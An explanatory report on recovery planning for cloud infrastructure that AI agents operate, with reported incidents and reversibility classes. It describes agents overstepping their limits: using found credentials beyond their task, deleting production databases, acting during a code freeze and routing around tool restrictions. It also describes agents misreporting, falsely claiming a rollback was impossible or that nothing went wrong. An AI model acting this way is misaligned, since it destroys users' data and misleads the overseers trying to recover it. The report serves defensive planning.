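# Reversibility Budgets and Recovery Planning for Infrastructure Operated by AI Agents

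## AI agents with access to infrastructure, and the vocabulary of recovery

Recovery planning means preparing to restore data and services after something goes wrong in a computer system. Companies have long planned for failed disks, fires and careless administrators, and they now have to plan for AI agents as well. An agent here is a language model that carries out a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a command shell, a database client or a cloud provider's programming interface (API). With these tools, an agent can create servers, change access rules, and enlarge or delete a database. Before giving an agent access, an organisation therefore has to decide what must be recoverable.

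The example is an imaginary small company with invented figures. It sells goods through a website, keeps its orders in a single database at a cloud provider, and backs up that database every night at 02:00.

### From an instruction to a deletion

Suppose an engineer at the company asks an agent to delete an old test copy of the order database to save money. The instruction goes to the harness, the program that runs the model, executes its tool calls and applies any permission rules. The harness passes the instruction to the model with a description of each available tool. The model cannot run anything itself. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, it outputs a structured request containing a tool's name and arguments, the application runs the operation, and the result goes back into the conversation. The model then requests another call or stops. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026)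 write in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* that a session may go through hundreds of these rounds. The harness can ask the user to approve each call, but Zhong and colleagues observe that people who face frequent prompts often approve everything or turn the prompts off.

In the company's case, the tool is a shell and the argument is a command that deletes a database by its identifier. The command needs a credential, a secret that shows the cloud provider whose authority the request carries. On a developer's machine, the credential usually sits in a configuration file or an environment variable, where the agent's commands can read it as easily as the developer's can. Many credentials are bearer tokens. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), the standard for these tokens, specifies that any party in possession of one can use it.

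The provider's software checks the request. Amazon Web Services (AWS) does this with Identity and Access Management (IAM). According to AWS's *How IAM works*, IAM matches the credential to a principal, which is the person, service or agent whose permissions the call uses, and then evaluates the policies that apply. It refuses everything by default, grants what a policy allows, and lets an explicit denial override any permission. The request contains the action, the resource, the principal and some contextual data such as the time and the IP address, but not the sentence the engineer typed. If the agent has entered the identifier of the live database instead of the test copy, and the engineer's account has permission to delete both, the request is valid and the live database is deleted.

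Abdelwahab describes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* how an agent used a token it found on a customer's machine to delete the customer's production storage at the hosting company Railway. Railway's API accepted the call as it would have accepted one from a command-line tool or an automated build.

A provider can tell agents from people only if something marks the agent's calls. AWS marks calls that pass through the servers it runs for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools. AWS said in March 2026 that its server could reach more than 15,000 of its APIs. A company can then write a policy that lets a developer delete files but refuses the same deletion when it comes through the agent. This marking has a large gap, which AWS itself describes. An agent with a shell can run the ordinary AWS command-line program, which sends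 the request under the developer's credential without a mark. The underlying account's permissions still apply on both routes, so the agent cannot delete anything the account cannot.

Companies gave those permissions to people. A developer may be allowed to delete everything in an account because the developer knows which parts are production and will think before touching them. AWS advises its customers to assume that an agent may use any permission it has, whether because it misreads the task, reasons incorrectly or follows instructions that an attacker has planted in its input. AWS adds that an agent can make thousands of calls in seconds. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) observes that the right to call a tool does not establish whether a mistake made with it can be undone. The paper judges that by what the principal can restore with the authority and recovery tools it already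 has. By that test, a copy that only the provider's staff can reach does not make the company's deletion undoable, even though the copy may later help the company.

### Infrastructure as code

Agents often change infrastructure through files instead of direct commands. Infrastructure as code is the practice of describing servers, networks and databases in configuration files, from which a program such as HashiCorp's Terraform builds them. HashiCorp's *What is Infrastructure as Code with Terraform?* explains that Terraform's language is declarative, meaning that the files describe the end state the user wants and Terraform works out the steps and their order.

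To do so, Terraform needs a record of what it has already built. This record, the state file, links each resource in the configuration to a real object at the provider. HashiCorp's *Purpose of Terraform State* gives the example of a server that the configuration names "foo" and the provider identifies as instance i-abcd1234. By default, Terraform keeps the state in a file on the machine where it runs, and HashiCorp's *State* page warns that a user who loses this file may lose the state. The servers and databases would keep running, but Terraform would no longer have a record linking them to its configuration.

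Three commands do most of the work, and HashiCorp's *Terraform workflow for provisioning infrastructure* describes them all:

- `terraform plan` compares the configuration with the real infrastructure, using the state file to match them up, and prints the changes needed. It changes nothing.
- `terraform apply` makes a fresh plan, shows it, asks for confirmation and carries it out. A user can tell it to skip the confirmation, or can hand it a saved plan so that it makes exactly those changes.
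- `terraform destroy` removes every object that the state file lists, again after asking. It has the same effect as deleting every resource from the configuration and then running apply.

If an agent removes the few lines describing the order database from a text file, the database is unaffected until the next apply, which will delete it. The state file determines what a destroy command reaches. HashiCorp notes that the command leaves alone whatever the current project does not manage, but this does not protect production if the state file in the working directory describes production.

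HashiCorp also calls destroy the inverse of apply. This is roughly true of machines and network settings, which a second apply will rebuild from the configuration, but not of data. The configuration specifies that an order database exists and how large it should be, but it does not contain the orders, so running apply after a mistaken destroy creates an empty database.

### A deletion at 23:00

Suppose the agent deletes the company's live database at 23:00 on a Tuesday. The data the company can recover depends on the copies it has.

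A snapshot is a copy of data as it stood at one moment. According to the *snapshot* entry in the Storage Networking Industry Association (SNIA) dictionary, it may cover files, a whole file system or some other container of data, depending on the system. A snapshot is often in the same system as the original, which makes it quick to restore but easy to lose along with the original. SNIA defines a backup as a copy that an organisation stores for recovery in case the original is lost or out of reach. *Data Integrity*, a chapter of Google's book on running large services, adds that a copy is only an archive if it cannot be loaded back into the application. Vanlightly's *Remediation* points out that deleting a server full of live customer data may be irrecoverable if there is neither a snapshot nor a backup.

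The company restores its backup from 02:00 that morning, but the 21 hours of orders placed between then and 23:00 are gone. At an average of ten orders an hour, 210 customers are waiting for goods that the company has no record of selling.

Whether this counts as a failure of planning depends on the company's recovery point objective (RPO), which is the maximum amount of recent work, measured in time, that it accepts losing. SNIA's *Recovery Point Objective* entry allows it to be zero. A company that backs up once a night can lose almost 24 hours of work if the deletion comes just before the next backup, so it cannot honestly promise a shorter RPO. A loss of 21 hours is within a 24-hour RPO but is a serious breach of a four-hour one.

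Definitions of RPO vary slightly. The *RPO* entry from NIST, the American standards institute, defines it as a point in time to which data must be recovered. Ohio State University's *What is a Recovery Point Objective (RPO)?* uses the term for both the loss a business can accept and the loss it should expect from its backup schedule. Keeping these separate is better because a planner needs to see the gap between them. In the university's example, a business sets its RPO at 48 hours because it can re-enter two days of work by hand. Similarly, if the order company emails a confirmation for every sale, its staff could retype the 210 orders from those emails, and it might reasonably accept a longer RPO than a company with no second record.

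Soft delete would have changed the outcome. It marks a resource as deleted and hides it from ordinary use but keeps the contents for a set time. The retention window is the time during which deleted or overwritten data can still be recovered. Google lists 15, 30, 45 and 60 days as common choices for soft-deleted data, while Railway holds deleted storage for 48 hours. With a 48-hour window, the order company could have undone Tuesday's deletion until 23:00 on Thursday without losing any orders that the database had accepted. This works only if someone notices the loss in time. People notice an empty database within minutes, but Google observes that a gradual loss may take days to attract the right person's attention.

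All of this assumes that the agent deleted only the database. Engineers use the term "blast radius" for everything that one mistaken action or one credential can damage. AWS calls this the "scope of impact" and tells customers to decide how much they can accept before they grant permissions. Railway issues some tokens that cover a single project and others that cover a whole account, and the token in its incident covered a whole account. If the order company's agent holds an account-wide token and the 02:00 backup is in that account, the agent can delete the backup too. The company would then lose every order it has taken, rather than 21 hours of orders. An independent backup is a copy that survives the deletion of the original and that the agent's credentials cannot destroy.

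### Data loss, downtime and disclosure

The missing orders are data loss. The website also cannot take new orders while the company restores its database, and that is downtime. AWS's *REL13-BP01 Define recovery objectives for downtime and data loss* defines the recovery time objective (RTO) as the longest acceptable delay between the interruption of a service and its restoration. If the restore takes three hours, the shop reopens at 02:00 on Wednesday, within an RTO of four hours. The company has still lost 21 hours of orders, which a faster restore would not recover. More frequent backups would reduce that loss but would not by themselves shorten the downtime.

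Google's chapter uses two examples to show why one percentage cannot cover both uptime and data integrity. A service that is up 99.99% of the time is down for about an hour a year, which most users would forgive. A two-gigabyte file in which 99.99% of the bytes are good may contain 200 kilobytes of garbage, enough to ruin most programs and databases. A long outage, however, can harm users in much the same way as data loss. Google describes an email provider that announced after a long outage that its users' mail was permanently lost, then recovered it several days later. By then, furious users had set up accounts elsewhere, and the recovery came too late to help them.

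A backup cannot undo disclosure, a rule Waghmare and Sufi state for their own classification. If the agent posts the company's customer list on a public page, the database is intact and the shop stays open. The company can take the page down, but it cannot make anyone who read the list forget it. A leaked password is slightly easier to remedy because the company can change it to prevent further use, but that does not undo any earlier use. Recovery planning therefore cannot replace access control. An agent that does not need the customer list should not be able to read it, however good the backups are.

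### Why plan for mistakes at all

Site reliability engineering (SRE) is the discipline of keeping large online services running by engineering methods. Its practitioners work to prevent failures such as bad deletions, but experience has taught them to assume that some will get through, and that the protective mechanisms will fail too, at inconvenient moments. SRE began at Google, and Google's *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering* counts among SRE's products the Wheel of Misfortune, an exercise in which engineers rehearse an outage. AWS's *Disaster Recovery (DR) objectives* likewise includes human error, along with natural disasters and attacks, among the one-time events that recovery objectives cover.

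In a study of 19 data recovery efforts at Google, the most common losses that users could see came from software bugs that deleted data or broke the links between records. The most devastating sudden deletions were caused by developers working on deletion code who did not know the existing codebase. An agent is often similarly unfamiliar with a system, since it knows only what it has learned from its training, instructions and tools. Among public reports of agents misusing files where the outcome was known, Zhong and colleagues judged the harm wholly or partly unrecoverable in 40%. People are probably more likely to report a disaster than a near miss, so the true share may well be lower, but it would have to be much lower before an organisation could ignore it.

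An organisation that accepts some mistakes has to say how much loss it will bear. In this report, a reversibility budget is a limit, set in advance, on the unrecoverable loss and recovery effort that an agent's actions may cause in a given period. The term has no standard definition. The closest research term is the "reversibility ratio" in *Revisable by Design* (2026), which is a property of a task, not a limit on loss. The word "budget" follows the error budget in site reliability engineering (SRE), which is the amount of failure a service is allowed over a period.

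As an illustration, the order company's budget might allow one lost hour of orders and one working day of repairs per quarter. That would rule out relying on a nightly backup alone, because the 23:00 deletion could by itself lose 21 hours of orders, 21 times the allowance. The company would have to copy its orders at least every hour, obtain a soft delete that the agent cannot switch off, or deny the agent permission to delete the database.

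## What reported agent data losses show about recovery

The order company's bad night closely resembles a real incident. At about 23:00 on 26 February 2026, an AI agent deleted the production database of DataTalks.Club, which runs online data engineering courses. The last nightly backup was from 02:00 that morning. Alexey Grigorev, the engineer who had set the agent to work, published an hour-by-hour account, *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, under the name alexeyondata. Two months later another agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, the small software company in the Railway incident mentioned earlier, and this time both the customer and Railway wrote about it. Both customers lost every recent copy they could reach, and both providers later recovered the data.

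### DataTalks.Club and the old state file

Grigorev was moving a different website, AI Shipping Labs, to AWS. He already managed the course platform with Terraform, and he put the new site in the same project so that the two could share a private network, which saved perhaps $5 to $10 a month. His agent, Claude Code, had recommended keeping them separate. Once they shared a project, a Terraform command meant for the new site could also affect the course platform.

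At about 22:00 Grigorev let the agent run `terraform plan` and then `terraform apply` on a new computer. The state file was still on his old one, so Terraform had no record of the existing resources and began creating everything again. Grigorev saw a long list of new resources, realised something was wrong and cancelled the apply. By then Terraform had created some of them, so his account contained duplicates alongside the live system, but he had not yet lost anything.

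He told the agent to identify the new resources with AWS's command-line program and to delete only those. Meanwhile, he copied the Terraform folder, including its state file, from the old computer and pointed the agent to the archive so that it could compare the two. The agent unpacked the archive, which replaced the current state file with the old one describing the course platform. Grigorev did not notice the swap.

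The agent then reported that it could not finish the job through the command-line program and would run `terraform destroy`, because Terraform had created the duplicates and could remove them more cleanly. That would have been reasonable with the state file in place a few minutes earlier, but the old one had since replaced it, so the command deleted the production database, the network, the server cluster and the load balancers. It ran with automatic approval, so Terraform did not wait for anyone to confirm the deletions.

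Grigorev found the course platform down and looked for the 02:00 snapshot, but the AWS console showed no snapshots. The event log recorded that AWS had made one that morning, but clicking on the entry opened nothing. Around midnight he opened a support ticket, then upgraded to a support plan that promises a response within an hour when a production system fails. The upgrade added about 10% to his AWS bill. Support replied in about 40 minutes and confirmed that the request had deleted the database and all its snapshots. However, AWS staff could see one snapshot that he could not.

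After a call of 40 to 60 minutes, the support engineer passed the case to an internal team. While he waited, Grigorev rebuilt the servers and network fairly quickly with Terraform, but he could not rebuild two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries that way. He began planning how to continue the course in progress without its records, and he expected the older records to be lost permanently. About 24 hours after the deletion, AWS restored the snapshot to his account and he recreated the database from it, including one table with 1,943,200 rows.

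If that snapshot was the one from 02:00, it would lack anything students submitted in the 21 hours before the deletion. Grigorev mentions no missing work, and there may have been little. A row count can show that a restore worked, but he would have needed a record of the day's submissions to know whether the restored data was complete.

Grigorev blames himself for delegating the Terraform commands and for relying on backups whose recovery he had never fully tested. He no longer lets agents run Terraform. He has also moved the state file to shared storage, set up backups that Terraform does not manage, and added a nightly restore test. He turned on deletion locks, which block deletion requests until someone removes the locks.

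### PocketOS and the single call

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the company's data loss to 24 April 2026. While the data was still missing, the founder, Jer Crane, posted an angry account on X titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. He identifies the agent as Cursor's coding agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

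The agent was working in staging, a test version of the system, when it encountered a credential that did not match. It looked for another and found a Railway token in a file unrelated to its task. It then sent Railway one `volumeDelete` request, which deleted the volume, or virtual disk, that held the production database. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds. He had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know that it could delete storage.

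When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it generated what he calls a confession. According to this text, the agent had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume. The guess may well be what went wrong, but the text is poor evidence for it because, as Live Science notes, a model generates such statements from patterns in its training data and the current conversation.

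Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. PocketOS restored its newest usable backup, which was three months old. On Saturday morning, rental companies had no record of the customers arriving to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Businesses that had joined PocketOS since the backup was made were missing from the restored database, but the payment company Stripe still had them on file and kept billing them. Crane expected that mismatch alone to take weeks to fix.

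More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway could not tell Crane whether it could recover the missing data. Railway did later recover it. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces a 27 April post in which Crane says Railway's chief executive has just told him so.

### Where Crane and Railway disagree

Railway's account, which Abdelwahab wrote after the recovery, matches Crane's on the call, the token's broad access and the lack of a confirmation step, but differs on the backups. Crane wrote that Railway kept a volume's backups in the volume itself, so one call destroyed both, and he quoted Railway's documentation as saying that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. According to Abdelwahab, the call set off a cascading deletion that made the backups "look unavailable" in the dashboard. Railway also keeps what it calls disaster backups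 off-site, whether or not the customer has set up any backups.

Abdelwahab does not say which copy Railway restored. The emphasis on off-site storage suggests that Railway used the disaster backups, although "look unavailable" could also mean that the customer's own backups still existed but were hidden. PocketOS could not restore from either that weekend.

They also disagree about whether customers can restrict Railway's tokens. Crane wrote that every token is in effect a master key, because customers cannot limit one by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab lists narrower tokens, including one for a single environment within a project, but concedes that Railway's token-creation page did not make the choice clear. Crane was therefore wrong about environments, and a token restricted to staging might have prevented the loss. His claim about operations is stronger, because the only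 method on Abdelwahab's list that offers permissions for particular operations is a login system for third-party applications. Crane may have had no simple way to create a token that could only manage domains.

Railway has since changed its API. Anyone who deleted a volume through the dashboard already had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions through the API, which scripts and agents use, took effect immediately. Railway's *Changelog #0288* announced that API deletions would have the 48-hour window too, and Abdelwahab adds that Railway now delays the deletion of the backups as well. With that window, Crane could probably have undone the deletion himself that afternoon instead of waiting about three days, because he knew of his loss within minutes. Other companies that built their protections into a dashboard may have the same gap, and a customer can check by deleting something worthless through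 the API and trying to get it back.

### Shorter cases

The best-known earlier case is from July 2025, when an agent on Replit, a platform for building software, deleted a live production database. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN et al., 2026) reports that it did so during a code freeze and despite repeated instructions to change nothing. Jason Lemkin, the investor who was using the agent, wrote on X that it had told him a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database, but the rollback worked. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he would have abandoned data that he could restore himself.

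Agents also understate losses. Zhong and colleagues found one report of an agent declaring that no problems had occurred just after it erased a file, and another of an agent making up recovery steps. An operator should therefore check the storage system directly before deciding what is lost.

A case from September 2026 ended worse, if the story is true. It rests on a single Reddit post, since deleted, in which a developer wrote that Claude Code had removed 48,218 working files in 103 seconds, as TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* reported. According to InternetUA's Ukrainian article *«Я щось зламав»* ("I broke something", 2026), the developer had asked the agent to repair copies of some files and leave the originals alone, and the first ten of eleven tasks went well. The last task was to rebuild a test copy containing 614 Windows folders that were actually pointers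 to the developer's live folders. When the agent cleared out the test copy, it followed the pointers and deleted the originals.

The developer used Git, a program that records earlier versions of files, but the agent deleted most of that record too. Git could still list thousands of file names but no longer had the contents to restore. Commenters on Reddit told the developer to regularly send the Git history to a remote server such as GitHub, where that cleanup could not have deleted it.

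In a case reported in November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber pages, and it deleted a year of his constitutional law lecture notes and his current syllabus. He recovered them from a copy in Dropbox, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages*. Without a second copy, the prospects of recovery are poor. In *Cursor Agent Completely Wiped My C: Drive*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a reply advises the user to stop writing to the disk and try recovery software, but warns that the chances are usually low on a solid-state drive. These drives clear deleted blocks for reuse, often soon after deletion.

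In several of these cases the agent was cleaning up or repairing something when it deleted the data. Grigorev's agent was removing duplicates that a mistaken apply had created. Crane's was trying to fix a credential problem. In Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup*, the agent mistook a developer's home directory for a temporary backup and wiped it to undo an error. Such deletions are easy to miss because the person watching expects things to disappear. Abdelwahab observes that people who realise they have made a mistake tend to stop and ask for help, while an agent tends to keep going and sometimes makes matters worse. Whoever spots an agent's mistake should therefore stop the agent before repairs begin, and should hesitate to let it make them.

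| Case | What the agent deleted | Call | Recovery paths the same call removed | Who recovered the data | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Production database | Several commands, without approval of each | None, contrary to the agent's statement | The user, by rollback | Not stated |
| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | Database, network and servers | `terraform destroy` with an old state file | All snapshots the customer could see | AWS restored a snapshot; Grigorev rebuilt the database from it | About 24 hours |
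| PocketOS, April 2026 | Volume holding the production database | One `volumeDelete` request | The volume's backups, as far as the customer could see | Railway | About three days |
| Reddit developer, September 2026 | 48,218 working files | Cleanup that followed folder pointers | Most of the local Git history | No recovery reported | None |
| William Baude, November 2026 | Lecture notes and syllabus | Deletion while renumbering pages | None that prevented recovery | Baude, through Dropbox | Not stated |

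The table leaves out a December 2025 AWS outage that involved Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, cites a *Financial Times* report that the outage followed changes engineers had allowed Kiro to make. Amazon attributes the outage to user error. Nolan mentions no lost data, so it was downtime, whatever its cause.

### Copies that only the provider could reach

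The DataTalks.Club and PocketOS deletions were both irreversible by Waghmare and Sufi's test when they happened, because neither customer could see or restore a usable recent copy. AWS and Railway, however, turned out to be able to reverse them. Railway describes the old API deletion as leaving "no recovery path", although it had recovered PocketOS's data, so that description is accurate only for customers.

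Customers can't count on a large provider to have a recoverable copy of data they delete. Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps its disaster backups for hardware failure, natural disasters and the loss of a data centre. A provider that keeps such backups for its own failures may not have promised to search them when a customer deletes the wrong thing. Providers also have a reason to erase deleted data promptly, since some customers delete personal records because they want them gone.

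Neither customer describes being entitled to the recovery he received. The support plan Grigorev bought promised a quick reply, but that reply could have been that no data remained. Crane waited more than a day without being told whether his data could be recovered, and he demanded, among other things, that providers publish how quickly they will recover data. By then his complaint had spread widely on X and Hacker News. It is impossible to tell whether the publicity sped up the recovery, but a customer without an audience should not count on the same treatment.

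Compensation is no more dependable. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI's business terms of May 2025 and Anthropic's commercial terms of June 2025 cap liability at twelve months of fees, with some exceptions. Replit's chief executive promised Lemkin a refund, but as a gesture of goodwill. As an illustration, suppose the order company pays $200 a month for its agent and its average order is worth $50. The cap would be $2,400, while the 210 missing orders would be worth $10,500. To recover even the $2,400, the order company would have to show that the AI company was liable.

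A recovery plan should not rely on a provider's hidden copy until the contract states which deleted resources the provider keeps, for how long, and how soon it will restore them on request. Even then, the copy may arrive too late. Grigorev's 24-hour wait would have been six times the order company's four-hour RTO.

### What a study of 290 reports measured

Individual stories cannot show how often agents' mistakes are recoverable. Zhong and colleagues tried to find out by collecting 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 were GitHub issues, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a US government database of software vulnerabilities. The researchers removed duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

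The researchers classified 158 reports as incidents with confirmed harm and 49 as exploits, meaning someone had demonstrated a working attack. The other 83 described weaknesses with no demonstrated effect. The figures on harm come from the 207 incidents and exploits. To label the reports, the researchers worked through 100 by hand, had an agent label all 290, and then reviewed its labels.

Of the reports with a known outcome, 40% involved unrecoverable losses, either total (23%) or partial (17%), such as work the user had not yet saved to Git. Another 29% of users recovered with substantial effort, for instance from backups, and 31% did so easily. Overwriting accounted for 44% of the reports, deletion for 39% and leaked secrets for 17%. A recovery plan that covers only deletion would therefore miss the largest group. Owners may also take some time to notice an overwritten file because it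 still exists under its old name.

In 68% of the reports that showed how the agent reacted, it carried on as if nothing had happened. By contrast, the user noticed the harm immediately in 83% of the reports that covered this point, noticed it later in 10%, and remained unaware in 8%. Most of the cases in which the user remained unaware were credential thefts reported by security researchers. A two-day retention window would probably have been long enough for most users in these reports, though not for everyone who noticed later.

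I would not apply the 40% to cloud databases. The study covers files, mostly on users' own machines, where no provider has a spare copy. The figure also depends on when each report was written. Someone classifying Crane's post on the day it appeared would have recorded a partial, permanent loss of three months' data, which would have been wrong two days later. Some of the data in the study may likewise have been recovered later without anyone reporting it. The agents in the study were also older than those in use at the end of 2026.

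The study's evidence is stronger on how safeguards failed, because each report is direct evidence that a given failure can happen. In 56 of the 290 reports, the agent did not follow explicit instructions, and in 28 of those, the instruction had dropped out of the text available to the model during a long session. In 77 reports, the agent used the shell to get around a restriction on its built-in file tools. An instruction not to delete anything may reduce accidents, but it does not help with recovery. The researchers' remedy is YoloFS, a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them.

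### Why public reports give no failure rate

Kumar and colleagues built a broader collection, the Agent Incident Registry, which has 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026. They gathered 602 candidates from incident databases, security advisories, news reports and other sources, and merged 115 duplicates. Every record has a source and a supporting quotation. The registry separates realised harm, where a real party suffered a consequence, from demonstrated harm, where someone showed that an attack or failure was possible. The researchers disclose a conflict of interest, since their employer sells security products for agents.

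| How the event became public | Records | With realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt observed in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| Safety failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Flaw disclosed by researchers or a vendor | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Accidental deletions count as safety failures. Across the registry, 184 of the 487 records (38%) involve realised harm. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself took the action, the share is 24%. Both shares depend mainly on how many security researchers published demonstrations, so neither is the chance that an agent will cause harm. One research website supplied 75 of the 336 records, and leaving it out raises the share among AI-action records to 31%. Leaving out the ten largest sources raises it to 40%.

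Public reports can't establish how often agents cause data losses, because they miss some losses and don't count the sessions in which a loss could have happened. Suppose 100 deletions were reported in a year. If agents with permission to delete ran a billion sessions that year and every loss became public, the rate would be one loss per 10 million sessions. If they ran 10 million sessions and only one loss in 50 became public, the rate would be one per 2,000 sessions, which is 5,000 times as high.

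A rising count is not conclusive either, because it may reflect more agents in use or more interest from journalists. The registry also cannot show which safeguards work, because successful safeguards rarely make the news and the sources for 390 of the 487 records do not say how any safeguard performed. Kumar and colleagues found too little information on reversibility to analyse it, so even this larger collection cannot show what share of losses were recoverable.

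An organisation can measure error and recovery rates for its own agents by logging every destructive call they make and recording which were mistakes and which of those it could undo. After some months, it will have figures that no collection of public reports can supply. Until then, it has to plan from the consequences of deleting each resource, which it can work out in advance, without assuming how likely a mistaken deletion is.

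## Classifying resources and actions by how far they can be undone

An organisation can work out what each repair would take, even though it can't know in advance what an agent will break. Waghmare and Sufi provide five classes for this, numbered R0 to R4. The table gives an example of each class at the order company, along with the default policy they suggest for it.

| Class | What recovery takes | Example at the order company | Default for the agent |
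|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, since nothing outside the agent has changed | Listing the servers in the account | Act |
| R1, restorable | The principal writes back a recorded prior state, and no outsider has seen the change | Editing a private configuration file after saving the old version | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable state at a bounded cost | Starting an unneeded server, then deleting it and paying for the hour | Ask, or draw on a pre-approved budget |
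| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Removing an engineer's access, which only another administrator can return | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing available will do it | Deleting the only copy of the orders, or publishing the customer list | Never act alone |

A person may still authorise an R4 action. The label only means that the agent should not take it on its own.

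R3 fits a deletion that the provider has promised to reverse on request. Grigorev had no such promise from AWS, so he had to plan for R4. R3 also includes any change to access, credentials or availability, even if it is easy to reverse. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that this puts two different ideas in one class.

The classes assume that a call does what the agent requested. They therefore cover an agent's mistakes, such as naming the wrong database, but not bugs in the tool. When a call has several effects, its class depends on the one that is hardest to undo. A call that the classifier doesn't recognise is R4.

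### Three conditions for an exact undo

For R1, Waghmare and Sufi require that the prior state was recorded in full, that the principal can write it back without another person's help, and that no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

Suppose the order company's agent changes the price of a $50 lamp to $5 at noon. The database keeps old prices and the agent can write to the price table, so the first two conditions hold. If a customer buys the lamp at 12:10, the third fails. The agent can still correct the price, but the company must now either honour the sale or cancel it and apologise, so the mistake has become compensable. An audit log alone would satisfy only the first condition, because it records the old price but doesn't give an account permission to restore it.

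The third condition, read literally, would exclude almost every change to a public website. Waghmare and Sufi soften it by ignoring incidental notifications, such as an automatic message that a setting has changed. Deliberately sending content to outsiders is R4 even if the sender can delete the stored message. They concede that the boundary between incidental notifications and deliberate sending needs clearer guidance.

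### A rival scheme and its ratio

*Revisable by Design* deals with users who change their minds while an agent is working. It classifies actions as idempotent, reversible, compensable or irreversible. These classes roughly match R0, R1, R2 and R4, and none corresponds to R3.

The two schemes classify email differently. *Revisable by Design* treats a sent email as compensable because the sender can send a correction. *Task-State Governance* (2026), a design for agents that operate graphical interfaces, also treats a cancellation message as compensation for a mistaken notification. Waghmare and Sufi classify an email to an outsider as R4. The right classification depends on the mistake. A second email can correct a wrong delivery date, but it can't undo the disclosure of another customer's home address. A harness usually can't distinguish between these kinds of mistakes, so R4 is the safer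 default.

The formal definitions in *Revisable by Design* need care. In words, an idempotent action is one that leaves the world unchanged, such as reading a file. The formula is

exec(a) ∘ exec(a) ≡ exec(a)

which means that doing the action twice has the same effect as doing it once. That is the usual meaning of "idempotent" in computing, and deletion satisfies it. Deleting the order database a second time changes nothing further. A programmer who implemented the formula would therefore put deletion in the class that never needs undoing. The formula that matches the words is exec(a) ≡ id, where id stands for leaving the world as it was.

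A reversible action is one with an exact inverse, and the paper's example is creating a file and then deleting it. Deleting a new file undoes its creation, but creating a file undoes a deletion only if someone saved the contents. Terraform's apply and destroy have the same asymmetry.

From these classes the paper derives a reversibility ratio for a task:

ρ = (idempotent tools + reversible tools) ÷ (all tools available for the task)

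An agent with one harmless tool and three tools with compensable or irreversible actions has a ratio ρ of 0.25. The paper states without proof that a run of n actions will contain on average at least (1 − ρ)n compensable or irreversible ones. This would hold if the agent used every tool equally often, but agents don't. One counterexample from the paper's own benchmark is a task to plan an event in 15 steps, which the researchers ran at ratios as low as 0.25. At that ratio, the bound requires at least 0.75 × 15 = 11.25 compensable or irreversible actions, but the first eight steps are all harmless or reversible, which leaves at most seven. A sound version would use the share of calls that go to tools with compensable or irreversible actions, which an organisation can only get from its logs.

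The ratio is also easy to inflate. An agent with one tool for reading and one for deleting has a ratio of 0.5. If a developer splits the reading tool into nine narrower ones, the ratio rises to 0.9, but the agent can still delete as much as before.

The experiments give the ratio little support. The researchers changed the user's request partway through simulated tasks and had a model score the results from 1 to 5. With no costly tools, their recovery method scored 0.19 points lower than an agent that had known the final request from the start. The gap was 0.77 at a ratio of 0.75, 0.68 at 0.5 and 0.44 at 0.25. Having some costly tools made recovery harder, but adding more did not make it harder still. The paper's text gives a gap of 0.87 at the lowest ratio, which doesn't match its table of scores. The paper's central claim, that no amount of planning skill can undo an irreversible action,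 is true by definition and doesn't depend on the ratio.

### One delete request, four outcomes

Both schemes are easy to misuse as a list of safe and dangerous tools. Amazon S3, AWS's file storage service, shows why such a list fails. Customers keep files, or "objects", in containers known as buckets, and a bucket's versioning setting determines whether S3 keeps earlier versions of each object. Suppose the order company's agent deletes a supplier's invoice. AWS's *DeleteObject* describes four possible results:

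- With versioning off, S3 permanently deletes the invoice.
- With versioning on, S3 adds a delete marker, a placeholder that becomes the current version. Anyone who requests the invoice gets a "not found" error, but the earlier versions are still in the bucket.
- If the request names a specific version, S3 permanently deletes that version, even with versioning on.
- With versioning suspended, S3 adds a delete marker but also permanently removes the version that has no ID, if there is one. Files that someone uploaded while versioning was off or suspended have no version ID, so these are the ones at risk.

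The same tool produces all four results. If no other copy exists, the first and third are irreversible, the second may be restorable, and whether the fourth can be undone depends on when someone uploaded the file.

Whether the second result is restorable depends on the principal's permissions. AWS instructs users to restore the invoice by deleting the delete marker by its version ID, which requires a separate permission, `s3:DeleteObjectVersion`. An agent with only the ordinary delete permission can hide the invoice but can't restore it this way. An agent with both permissions can restore it, but can also destroy every old version. A safer arrangement is to let the agent read old versions and upload new ones. It can then download the old invoice and upload it again without permission to destroy any version.

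A deletion that can be undone today may become permanent later. AWS's *Deleting object versions from a versioning-enabled bucket* explains that customers can set a lifecycle rule to permanently remove old versions. Once the rule has removed the old versions of a deleted file, the file can't be restored. An agent with permission to edit lifecycle rules can therefore destroy old versions without sending a delete request. For accounts that must not delete anything, AWS recommends denying this permission along with the two delete permissions.

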